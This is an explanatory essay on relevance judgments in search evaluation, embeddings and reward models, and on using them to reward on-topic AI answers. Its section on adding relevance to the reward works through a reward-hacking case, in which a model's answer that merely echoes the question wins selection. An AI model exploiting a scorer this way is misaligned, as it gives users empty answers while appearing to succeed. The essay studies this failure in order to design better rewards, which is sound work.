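# Relevance judgments in information retrieval as a guide to rewarding on-topic AI answers

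## Relevance judgments, text embeddings and reward models

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the texts in a large collection that meet a request. Since the 1950s, its researchers have needed a way to tell good search systems from bad ones, and they settled on relevance judgments as their main tool. To make a relevance judgment, an assessor reads a request and a text, then labels the text relevant or not relevant, or gives it a grade in between. Decades of work on these labels have taught researchers a good deal about how people decide that a text is on topic, how often they disagree, and how much can be concluded from their labels.

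Developers of language models now have a similar task. A model can write well but off topic, and a developer who wants to correct this through training needs a measure of how closely an answer keeps to its question. The measures that take the least computation use text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how close two texts are. The developer then includes the measure in the reward, the score that training increases. What search researchers learned about relevance may not hold once a model is trained on it, and rewarding closeness between embeddings may not be safe.

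A question expresses only part of a person's information need, which is what they want to know or do. For example, someone who asks "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" may be deciding whether to eat Sunday's leftover rice for dinner on Tuesday.

### The test collection

Search researchers mostly use test collections to evaluate their systems. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) lists three components: a set of texts, a set of requests, and relevance judgments that record which texts are relevant to which requests. A researcher loads the texts into a search system, submits the requests one by one, and checks the returned lists against the judgments. The lists for all the requests form a "run".

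Later collections followed a pattern set at Cranfield, an English aeronautics college whose librarian, Cyril Cleverdon, wanted to compare ways of indexing papers. In his first large test, a search succeeded only if it found the one paper the question was based on. For the second, in the 1960s, he gathered papers cited in about 200 recent articles. The researchers who wrote those articles stated the question their work addressed and rated each cited paper on a five-step scale, from a complete answer to no interest, with useful background in between. Students then checked all 1,400 papers against all 221 questions, about 309,000 pairs, and went back to the researchers with any other papers that looked relevant.

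Nobody can judge half a million newspaper articles for every request. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling instead. It became standard practice through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. The organizers send the same texts and requests to many research groups. Each group runs its own search system and returns a ranked list for every request. The organizers merge the top of each list, often the first 100 texts, into a pool and remove duplicates. An assessor reads only the pool, and every text outside it counts as not relevant.

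Pooling greatly reduces the number of judgments needed. The TREC collection of 1999 has about 525,000 texts and 50 requests, so a complete set would need 26 million judgments. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that the actual number was 86,830, drawn from 71 runs. They also tested whether the collection could fairly evaluate neural search systems, which did not exist in 1999. These systems might find relevant texts that no older system had put in the pool, and the collection would then penalize them. The researchers built new pools from five newer runs and 52 leftover ones, and had assessors read the 3,842 unjudged texts. Only 158 were relevant. Adding the new judgments hardly changed the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from -1 to 1, was above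 0.99 between the rankings from the old and enlarged sets of judgments.

That is good evidence for pooling as a way to rank search systems over a fixed set of texts. But pooled judgments don't cover an answer that a language model has just written, because it didn't exist when the assessors did their reading. A developer who wants to score thousands of new answers therefore needs an automatic scorer, which the stored judgments can at best help to check or train.

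Each classic TREC request has a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative, which sets out in more detail what counts as relevant. A narrative for the rice question might read: "A relevant text gives a storage time for cooked rice in a household refrigerator. Texts that cover only raw rice, or only freezing, are not relevant." Without the narrative, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a page on freezing is relevant.

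Early TREC assessors gave generous yes-or-no labels, passing a text if any part of it was relevant. Sanderson reports that when the relevant texts for 38 requests were later re-read, about half were judged only marginally relevant. Graded labels address this problem. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used the scale below in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* for passages retrieved for search-engine questions. The examples, which are for the rice question, are invented.

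| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The passage is about the question and contains the exact answer | A food-safety note on storing cooked rice |
| 2, highly relevant | There is an answer, but it is unclear or buried in other matter | A long post on weekly meal planning that mentions the storage time once |
| 1, related | The passage seems related but does not answer | A guide to cooking rice |
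| 0, irrelevant | The passage has nothing to do with the question | A page on growing tomatoes |

When Craswell and colleagues needed a yes or no, they counted grade 1 as not relevant for passages but as relevant for whole documents. Anyone who turns grades into a reward has to make the same choice about the cooking guide. Grades also mean different things on different scales. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes requests of two or three sentences, which the organizers split into smaller parts. A text gets a 2 for covering one part, a 3 for two or three parts and a 4 for four or more.

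To score a whole ranked list, researchers commonly use nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the grades, with less credit for texts further down, and divides by what the best possible order would have earned. In the original version, which Sanderson sets out, the discounted sum over the first *n* texts is

$$\text{DCG}(n) = rel(1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{rel(i)}{\log_2 i}$$

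where *rel(i)* is the grade of the text in place *i*. Suppose a search system answers the rice question with the cooking guide (1), then the tomato page (0), then the food-safety note (3), and suppose these are the only texts with judgments. The sum is 1 + 0/1 + 3/1.58, or 2.89. The best order is 3, 1, 0, which earns 3 + 1/1 + 0, or 4. So nDCG is 2.89/4 = 0.72.

The logarithm of 2 to base 2 is 1, so this version does not discount second place, and swapping the top two texts does not change the score. A widely used variant replaces each grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, and divides by the logarithm of *i* + 1. It gives the same list 0.59, because it lowers the score more when the best text comes last. Since the measure divides by the score of the best possible ordering of the available texts, a high value does not mean that any of them answers the question. For example, if a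 collection holds nothing on rice except cooking guides, a system that returns them all at the top scores a perfect 1.

### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a model computes from a text of any length. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. A last step reduces these vectors to one. This step is also called pooling, but it is unrelated to the pooling of search results. One common method is to average all the token vectors, as in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026). Another keeps only the final token's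 vector, which in a model that reads from left to right is the only one influenced by the whole text. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which presents a search model for Persian, uses this method.

Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the rice question has the vector (1, 2, 2) and the food-safety note has (2, 1, 2), the top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each vector has length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tomato page at (2, -2, 1) would have a cosine of 0 with the question. Doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the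 vectors' directions.

For the cosine to be of any use, texts that belong together have to point in similar directions, and contrastive training brings that about. The developer collects matched pairs, such as questions with passages that answer them, and feeds them to the model in batches. For each question, the passages that belong to the other questions in the batch serve as wrong answers. With *B* pairs in the batch and *s* for the cosine between question *i* and passage *j*, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

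$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the right passage's share of the total, and training adjusts the model to increase it. This pulls the matched pair together and pushes the question away from the other passages. The temperature, τ, sets how much small gaps between cosines matter. *Yalda-Embedding* uses 0.05. With that temperature, if the rice question has a cosine of 0.8 with its own passage and 0.6 and 0.2 with two others, the right passage gets 98% of the total and the loss is about 0.02. If the 0.8 and the 0.6 are swapped, the share drops to 2% and the loss rises to about 4.

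The loss defines relevance only through the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues list several common types, including titles with the body of the page, questions with forum answers, posts with comments, and sentences with paraphrases. They also distinguish similarity, a symmetric relation between two texts with nearly the same meaning, from relevance, a one-way relation from a request to a text that meets it. The same cosine has to measure both. A model trained mainly on paraphrases would place the rice question very close to "For how many days can I refrigerate cooked rice?", which doesn't answer it.

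The choice of wrong answers also affects what an embedding model learns. *Yalda-Embedding* takes them only from the rest of the batch, so the wrong answers to the rice question are mostly passages on unrelated subjects, and training seldom requires the model to distinguish an answer from a cooking guide. Many developers therefore add "hard negatives", wrong answers chosen because they resemble the right one, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* does. Experiments are needed to show how far embeddings still confuse texts that share a subject.

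### Reward models

Asking people to grade every answer that a model produces in training would be too slow, so a reward model grades the answers instead. Wu (2025) describes the standard method in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of how language models learn from rewards. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains the reward model, usually a transformer with an added output that produces a single number, to give the chosen answer the higher score.

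The training loss goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write *r(x, y)* for the score of answer *y* to question *x*. The probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big)}$$

The loss on one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. For a question with one right passage and one wrong one, the contrastive loss is the same formula, with the cosine divided by the temperature in place of the score.

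The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the rice question would not change it. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same question, much as a system's nDCG is meaningful in comparison with another system's nDCG on the same collection.

Developers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. One current algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline, making answers above it more likely and answers below it less likely. This process repeats over many questions. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to the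 user's question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged.

Both methods search for high scores, and the score is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants. The search can therefore raise the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking. Wu lists it among the hazards of trained reward models, along with overfitting and bias.

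### Adding relevance to the reward

An overall preference score combines everything that people like about an answer, so a polished answer to a related but different question can score well. An obvious remedy is to score relevance separately. Wu describes a 2023 system that does this, Fine-Grained RLHF, which used human feedback on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness for separate segments of an answer. A simpler version, which needs no human feedback on relevance, multiplies the cosine similarity between the question and answer embeddings by a weight and adds the result to the preference score.

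Suppose a model writes three answers to the rice question. The first states a storage time in a plain sentence. The second is a well-written essay on cooking rice. The third just repeats the question: "Many people wonder how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge is an important question." The scores are invented but plausible.

| Answer | Preference score | Cosine with question | Total, weight 0 | Total, weight 3 | Total, weight 5 |
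|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | **3.40** | 5.00 |
| Cooking essay | 1.6 | 0.55 | **1.60** | 3.25 | 4.35 |
| Echo | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 3.25 | **5.15** |

With no relevance term, best-of-N selection picks the essay. With a weight of 3, it picks the plain answer, as the designer intended. With a weight of 5, it picks the echo. This is a small example of reward hacking, because the echo has a higher relevance score than the other two answers but teaches the person with the leftover rice nothing.

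Search researchers know a great deal about scores of this kind, but they built them mainly to compare systems. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a TREC evaluation on COVID-19 literature, assumes that the run with the higher score comes from the better system. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) lists simplifications that TREC inherited from Cranfield, including that topical similarity stands for relevance and that the relevance of one text does not depend on any other. If these distort the scores of all systems about equally, the scores can still rank the systems correctly. Distortions are a bigger problem in training, because the model can learn to exploit any that raise its score.

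Some search developers do train on relevance judgments, so the contrast is not absolute. Sanderson traces "learning to rank", which tunes a ranking function on a test collection, back to the late 1980s, and *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) lists inexpensive optimization as an advantage of test collections. But the best measure for judging a system need not be the best one to train it on. Sanderson cites an experiment that judged systems by the share of relevant texts in their first ten results. Systems trained on a measure that uses the whole list scored better than systems trained on the top-ten measure itself.

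A ranking function can only reorder texts that other people wrote for their own reasons, but a language model writes the text and so can fit it to the scorer. TREC has further protection because research groups submit their runs before the assessors start judging the pool, and the assessors, as Voorhees and colleagues point out, do not know which system found which text. In reinforcement learning, the scorer is in place from the first step, and every update moves the model towards whatever the scorer rewards.

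## Deciding what counts as an on-topic answer

A developer who wants to reward relevance must decide which answers are relevant, but search researchers have never agreed on a definition of relevance. At a conference in 1958, Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from "user relevance", which depends on what the person needs. Most later definitions develop one side of that distinction. In *Relevance*, Mizzaro (1997) traced the debate through about 160 papers and still described relevance as a concept that nobody fully understood.

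### Topical relevance

A text is topically relevant if it is about the subject of the request. An assessor needs only the request and the text to judge this. Topical relevance doesn't depend on who is asking, what that person already knows or whether the text is true.

Fairthorne defended those omissions in 1963. According to Mizzaro, Fairthorne wanted relevance to depend only on the words of the request and the document, because any text is relevant to any request from some individual's point of view. The page on growing tomatoes is relevant to the rice question if the person is planning a rice salad. An assessor who allowed for every such person could never mark a text irrelevant. Foskett added in the early 1970s that relevance to a request is public, so people in a field can settle it by consensus, while relevance to an information need is private.

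According to *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), topical relevance has long been popular for a more practical reason: people can label it fairly easily, whereas usefulness varies with context and task and is hard to observe.

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "topical", though. Saracevic (2007) gives aboutness as the test, but also describes a stricter version that Soergel proposed in 1994, under which a text must be able to help answer the question. If someone asks how to store cooked rice, a reply that just repeats the question is about the right topic, but it fails Soergel's test because it can't help anyone answer the question.

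The main objection to topical relevance is that useful texts are sometimes about a different topic. Saracevic cites a decade of work by Swanson and Smalheiser, who connected findings from areas of medicine that had seemed unrelated. Clinical tests later confirmed the connections. An assessor who judged by topic would have had no reason to mark a paper from the other area as relevant.

Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that nobody can measure the distance between two documents or topics. Embedding models now produce a distance score for any pair of texts, but the score depends on the pairs they were trained on, so having one doesn't prove him wrong.

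### Logical relevance and utility

In 1971 William Cooper proposed to define relevance by proof. Under his definition, a sentence is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of premises that entails an answer, which means that the answer no longer follows if any premise is missing. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval*, puts it in symbols:

$$\text{relevant}(s, r) \iff \exists M\,\big(s \in M \;\wedge\; M \models r \;\wedge\; M \setminus \{s\} \not\models r\big)$$

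Here *s* is the sentence, *r* is an answer or its negation, *M* is a set of premises, and ⊨ means "entails".

Suppose someone asks whether Sunday's leftover rice is safe to eat on Tuesday, and suppose that three days is the right storage time. The answer "yes" follows from three premises:

- Cooked rice is safe for three days in the fridge.
- This cooked rice went into the fridge on Sunday.
- Tuesday is less than three days after Sunday.

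All three sentences are relevant, because the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is removed. "Rice is a cereal" is irrelevant, because the proof works just as well without it. The sentence about Tuesday is relevant even though it has nothing to do with rice. The best argument for Cooper's definition is that it picks out the texts that contribute to an answer, whatever their subject.

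The premises have to come from a fixed stock, such as the sentences stored in a search system. Otherwise anyone could make almost any sentence relevant by inventing a second premise. For example, "Tomatoes need sun" and "If tomatoes need sun, the rice is safe" together entail that the rice is safe, though neither does alone.

Cooper's definition counts a whole document as relevant if any one of its sentences is, so a model rewarded under it could bury a storage time in 3,000 words on rice without losing any reward. Entailment also doesn't require the premises to be true, so a false sentence such as "Cooked rice is safe for ten days in the fridge" fits into the same proof and can be logically relevant.

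According to Mizzaro, Cooper argued in 1973 that evaluations of search systems should use utility, which depends on accuracy, credibility, recency, authorship and other factors besides the topic. People use search systems to get help with something, and an on-topic text that is ten years out of date may not help them. To judge utility, an assessor has to check facts and sources as well as read the text.

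### The person's situation and state of mind

In 1973, Patrick Wilson tried to improve on Cooper's definition with what he called situational relevance, which depends on the person's situation, goals and existing information. He allowed inductive reasoning and probability as well as deduction. "Most two-day-old rice is safe" doesn't entail that Sunday's rice is safe, but it makes that more likely, so Wilson could count it as relevant.

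Two people can ask the same question and need different texts because each has a different stock of information. One person remembers putting the rice in the fridge on Sunday and only needs to know how long it keeps. Another knows how long rice keeps but has found an undated box of it. Telling the second person the storage time adds nothing, and the most relevant text for them would be a note on the lid with the date. An assessor could not tell from the wording of the question which of them had asked it.

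Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, applied Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of everyday conversation to searching. In a 2004 statement of the theory, which Saracevic quotes, relevance rises with the positive cognitive effects of what a person takes in and falls with the effort of processing it. In Harter's account, a text is relevant if it changes the reader's state of mind in a given context. The information need is itself a state of mind, so it shifts with every relevant text the person finds.

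Harter argues largely from his own research interests. He wrote a paragraph describing what he wanted to know, and showed that a search based on it would miss several documents he had found in other ways and judged relevant. Unlike the others, his definition also explains why a second copy of a perfect answer is worthless to someone who has just read the first. Because it counts effort against a text, it is also the only definition so far that directly penalizes padding.

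In *Relevance reconsidered*, Saracevic (1996) objects that Harter considers only vague needs, although studies of searchers have found needs ranging from vague to well defined. The objection is fair for many questions people ask a language model. Someone who wants a storage time for rice will probably still want a storage time after reading a page about it. Saracevic's later review adds that Sperber and Wilson argued from invented conversations, and that in the two decades since their theory appeared, nobody had tested it or Harter's version of it.

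### Two ways of sorting the definitions

Saracevic did not choose a winner. He distinguishes five kinds of relevance, each with its own test:

- System relevance is the match that a search system computes between a query and a text. Researchers test it by comparing systems.
- Topical relevance depends on aboutness.
- Cognitive relevance, which covers Harter's idea, depends on whether the text is informative and new to the person.
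- Situational relevance, under which Saracevic also places utility, depends on whether the text helps with a decision or a problem.
- Affective relevance depends on satisfaction or a sense of success.

In his view, these kinds of relevance interact, and none is the only one that counts. That is sensible advice for someone studying searchers, but a developer has to give each answer a single score.

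Saracevic's 1975 template is more helpful here. He found that nearly every definition of relevance names a measure, a kind of fit, a thing to judge, something to judge it against, and a judge. In the reward from the previous section, an embedding model is the judge, and it uses the cosine to measure how close an answer is in meaning to the wording of a question, without considering the person with the leftover rice.

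Mizzaro sorts the kinds of relevance more finely, along four dimensions. The thing judged can be a surrogate (such as a title or an abstract), the document, or the information that a person takes from it. It can be relevant to the query typed into the system, the request in ordinary language, the need as the person perceives it, or the real need. The judgment can cover the topic, the task, the context, or any combination of these, which makes seven options. These three dimensions give 3 × 4 × 7, or 84 kinds, and the fourth, time, multiplies that number.

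The four versions of the need can differ a good deal. In Mizzaro's example, a professor asks a student for a paper on practical applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student thinks the topic is information retrieval and leaves out the word "practical" when he describes it to a librarian. The librarian types "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". A search system could answer that query perfectly and still not give the student what he really needs, an explanation of information filtering.

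Mizzaro places the relevance used at Cranfield and TREC near the bottom of his ordering, since it compares a surrogate with a request on topic alone. He places at the top the relevance of the information received to the real need, for topic, task and context together. He warns that the closer researchers come to this "real" relevance, the harder it is to measure, and he recommends a compromise. But his ordering can't show how far a given compromise is from "real" relevance because, as Saracevic points out, it ranks the kinds of relevance without giving the distances between them.

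Mizzaro also distinguishes the relevance a judge is asked to assess from the material the judge can see. A developer may want to know whether an answer met someone's real need, but an assessor who sees only the question and the answer must guess what that need was. A TREC narrative reduces the guesswork by describing the need in writing, but most questions put to a language model come without one.

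### Six replies to one question

The choice of definition can change the reward. Suppose someone with leftover rice asks, "Reheating makes old rice safe, so how many days can I keep it in the fridge?" The first half is false, because some bacteria that grow in cooked rice leave a toxin that survives reheating. The person doesn't know this, wants a safe dinner and believes whatever the reply says. The right storage time is three days. Under Cooper's logical definition, any statement that gives a number of days counts as an answer.

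| Reply | Topical (aboutness) | Logical (Cooper, 1971) | Situational (Wilson) | Psychological (Harter) | Utility (Cooper, 1973) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short: "Cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct but padded: the same sentence at the end of a long essay on rice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less | Yes, but less |
| On topic and wrong: "Cooked rice keeps for ten days in the fridge." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
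| Restatement: "You would like to know how many days cooked rice keeps in the fridge." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Correction: "Reheating doesn't make old rice safe, because some toxins survive it." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't advise on food safety." | No | No | No | Hardly | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. The correction fails Cooper's logical test only because it gives no number of days. If the question had been whether last week's rice is safe after reheating, the correction would be an essential premise. Wilson's definition could also support either entry. Mizzaro classes situational relevance as relevance to the need the person perceives, and this person sees no need to hear about toxins. The table's entry is based instead on the person's goal, which is a safe dinner.

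The wrong reply passes every test except utility. It is relevant under Harter's definition because it changes what the reader believes. The 2004 version of Sperber and Wilson's theory counts only positive effects, so it would probably exclude the reply, which gives the reader a false belief about food safety. Anyone who wants a relevance score to penalize errors therefore has to include truth in the definition of relevance.

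The definitions also differ in whether relevance depends on who is asking. Under the topical and logical definitions, relevance depends on the words and, in Cooper's case, on the stock of premises, so one label can apply to everyone who asks the question. The labels in the situational, psychological and utility columns apply only to the person described above the table. For example, the short answer would not be psychologically relevant to a food scientist who already knows the storage time.

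Relevance to a person also changes with time. If the person reads the short answer and then the padded one, the second is as topical as before but adds nothing new except the essay. Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan centred their 1990 account on this change, describing relevance as a relation between information and need "at a certain point in time". The effect is easy to overlook when a reward model scores single answers, but in a long conversation, scoring topical relevance would reward the model for giving the same correct answer at every turn.

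### A narrow or a broad definition

Before choosing a scorer, a developer has to decide which of the six replies should score well. Otherwise the choice of scorer determines this by accident, as with the echo in the previous section.

A narrow definition of relevance leaves truth, safety and length to other scores. Assessors can apply it without checking facts or imagining the user's circumstances, and a low score means that the answer didn't address the question. If relevance also covered accuracy, a low score could mean that the answer was wrong, off topic or both, and the developer wouldn't know what to fix.

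Checking only whether a reply is about the question's topic is not enough, because the restatement would pass. Cooper's logical definition suggests a better test, in which the assessor asks only whether the reply would answer the question if it were true. The short, padded and wrong replies pass this test. The restatement and the refusal fail, and so does the correction, unless the developer adds a rule that pointing out a mistake in the question also counts.

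That rule makes a large difference once the scores are combined. Suppose a reply gets a relevance score of 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it doesn't, and a separate truth score of 1 if it states nothing false.

| Reply | Relevance | Truth | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but padded | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On topic and wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restatement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
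| Correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correction ties with the wrong answer, the restatement and the refusal whether the developer adds the scores or multiplies them. The extra rule raises the correction's relevance to 1, so it ties with the two correct replies instead. No other way of combining the scores can replace the rule, because without it the correction and the restatement have the same scores.

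The case for a broad definition is that people want useful answers, and an answer can be on topic without being useful. Mizzaro gives the example of a database divided equally between books, journal articles and conference papers. If the person wants only books and the system ignores this, about two thirds of the texts it finds will be on topic but wrong for the task.

The old complaint that nobody can observe usefulness is also somewhat weaker now. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a language model reads a retrieved text, researchers can tell whether the text helped by comparing the model's answers with and without it. They add that the same text may help one model and not another, much as Wilson argued about people. This method only covers texts that a model reads before answering, so it doesn't show whether the answer helped the person who asked.

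A 1988 experiment by Regazzi, cited by Mizzaro, suggests that the choice of definition may matter little in practice. It found no significant difference between judgments of relevance to topic alone and judgments of relevance to topic, task and context. But the assessors saw only document surrogates, which seldom reveal whether a document is accurate or tedious. The definitions also differ most on restatements and confident errors, which a model may learn to write if it is rewarded for them.

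A broad definition that includes what Saracevic calls affective relevance, such as the user's satisfaction, would largely duplicate the preference score. Someone who hopes to eat week-old rice will be happier with the answer "ten days" than with "three", even though eating the rice could make them ill.

The narrow test, with the rule about mistaken questions, is therefore the better choice for the relevance part of a reward, provided that other scores cover truth, safety and length. Only experiments can show whether labels made this way track usefulness, which is a question of construct validity, or how well a measure fits what it is supposed to measure.

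The reward as a whole still needs a broad target, which the developer can set by ranking sample replies before training. For the rice question, the best reply would give the three-day limit and add that reheating won't make older rice safe. The short answer comes next if the rice is from Sunday and dinner is on Tuesday, but the correction may be worth more if the rice is a week old. The refusal should rank above the wrong answer because the wrong answer could make someone ill, even though it does better than the refusal in every column of the table except utility.

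## Collecting human judgments and measuring how far assessors agree

A developer who adopts the narrow test, whether a reply would answer the question if it were true, still needs people to apply it to real answers, and they will disagree about some of them. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes how widely two organizations disagreed in the early 1950s when they compared their indexing systems. Each organization indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and judged what it found. One counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the two sets were mostly different. After each reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the comparison ended there.

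Later researchers avoided dealing with disagreement between judges by using one judge for each request. This hides the disagreement, but a different judge would still have produced different labels. The amount of disagreement depends partly on who the judges are, what they know about the information need and how many grades they can choose from.

### Who judges

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, divided assessors into three classes:

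- Gold assessors wrote the request themselves and are experts in the task.
- Silver assessors are experts in the task but did not write the request.
- Bronze assessors did not write the request and are not experts.

They found low agreement between the classes of assessor, and switching classes changed the scores and rankings of search systems slightly but consistently.

For the rice question, a food scientist would be a silver assessor and a crowd worker would usually be a bronze one. The person with the leftover rice doesn't fit the scheme, because they have the need but not the expertise. Many people who ask a language model questions must be in the same position. They know what they wanted to find out, but they can't tell that "ten days" is wrong. The narrow test doesn't measure truth, so for that test an assessor's knowledge of the need matters more than expertise.

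Soboroff explains that at TREC, the person who invents a request also judges the pool for it. This takes a lot of labor. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) cite his figure of six contractors working for two to four weeks on one TREC task, which typically covers a few dozen requests. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to judge the court's own rules against 46 requests. The auditors produced 3,048 judgments in about a month. At that pace, the four auditors would need more than two years to label every answer once in a training run with 10,000 questions and eight answers to each.

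Experts tend to agree with each other more than other people do, though not by much. Saracevic summarizes a 1967 study by Rees and Schultz, in which 153 people judged 16 documents for a real research project on diabetes. Agreement was 56 to 58% among medical experts and 40 to 44% among medical librarians. Also in 1967, Cuadra and Katter compared psychology students at four levels of experience. The correlation between students' ratings was 0.41 at the lowest level and 0.44 at the highest.

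People don't reliably reproduce their own labels either. In 1964 Resnick and Savage had 46 technical professionals mark which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their interests, then do it again a month later. Those who saw the full documents agreed with themselves 54% of the time, and those who saw only citations did so 70% of the time. Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency, but a person's interests can also change in a month, and on Harter's definition the relevance of the documents would then have changed too.

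### Narratives and grades

Evaluators use narratives to keep assessors in agreement. Keller, Fröbe and Engelmann (2026) write in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-language-model Relevance Judgments* that evaluators also use them to stop assessors from marking too many texts relevant. But a narrative commits assessors to one reading of the request. If it excludes pages about freezing, the labels will be wrong for someone willing to freeze the rice.

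A scale with more grades records more information, but it also gives assessors more boundaries to disagree about. The auditors in *NormasTCU* had three grades, and the middle one covered both documents that answered part of the request and documents on a related subject, so a document that answered none of the request could get the same grade as a partial answer.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for TREC's 2019 deep learning collection, using TREC's four grades for passages. In a pilot on ten requests, their assessors gave the top grade to 11.8% of texts, compared with 1.5% for the original assessors. They gave the second-highest grade to 10.8%, compared with 30.8% for the original assessors. The new assessors said they were unsure what separated a relevant text from a highly relevant one.

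### Overlap and kappa

Suppose assessors A and B each judge the same 100 texts for the rice question, with these results:

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not relevant | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They give the same label to 75 texts, so their raw agreement is 0.75. That makes them look better than they are, because two people who usually say "not relevant" will often agree by luck. Overlap leaves out the texts that both reject:

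$$\text{overlap} = \frac{20}{20 + 10 + 15} = 0.44$$

Cohen's kappa keeps all 100 texts and corrects for luck. A calls 30% of the texts relevant and B calls 35% relevant. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "relevant" for 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 of the texts and "not relevant" for 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, which makes a chance agreement of 0.56. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

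$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} = 0.43$$

*Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 textbook, gives the rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.8 is good agreement, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. The exact cutoffs depend on what the labels are for.

Kappa also depends on which texts the assessors see. If A and B had judged another 900 texts about tomatoes and rejected them all, they would still disagree about the same 25 texts and their overlap would still be 0.44, but their raw agreement would rise to 0.975 and their kappa to 0.60.

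Answers from a good language model cause the reverse problem, because nearly all of them are on topic. In *ragR* (2026), which presents software for building and testing models that answer from retrieved texts, two people rated the relevance of answers in three experiments. In two, they rated every answer fully relevant. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa is 0/0 and undefined. In the third, they disagreed on one answer out of 30, for 96.7% agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.79. If one had accepted all 30 answers and the other 29, agreement would have been the same but kappa would have been 0. Kappa is informative only if the developer includes some off-topic answers in the sample.

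The weighted kappa in that experiment is a version for graded labels that penalizes large gaps between grades more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), on searching engineering drawings, reports both plain and weighted kappa for one expert and two trained raters who used three grades. Across the three pairs, plain kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 and weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.69. Most disagreements were therefore probably between neighbouring grades, which would distort a reward less than confusing the top grade with the bottom one.

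### New labels for old collections

Several researchers have collected a second set of labels for texts that already had one, then checked whether the evaluation came out differently.

In *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (1969), Lesk and Salton had eight people write 48 requests and judge 1,268 abstracts against them. Each person then judged abstracts against six requests that somebody else had written. Burgin (1992) used a cystic fibrosis collection with four sets of judgments, made by the person who wrote each request, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer.

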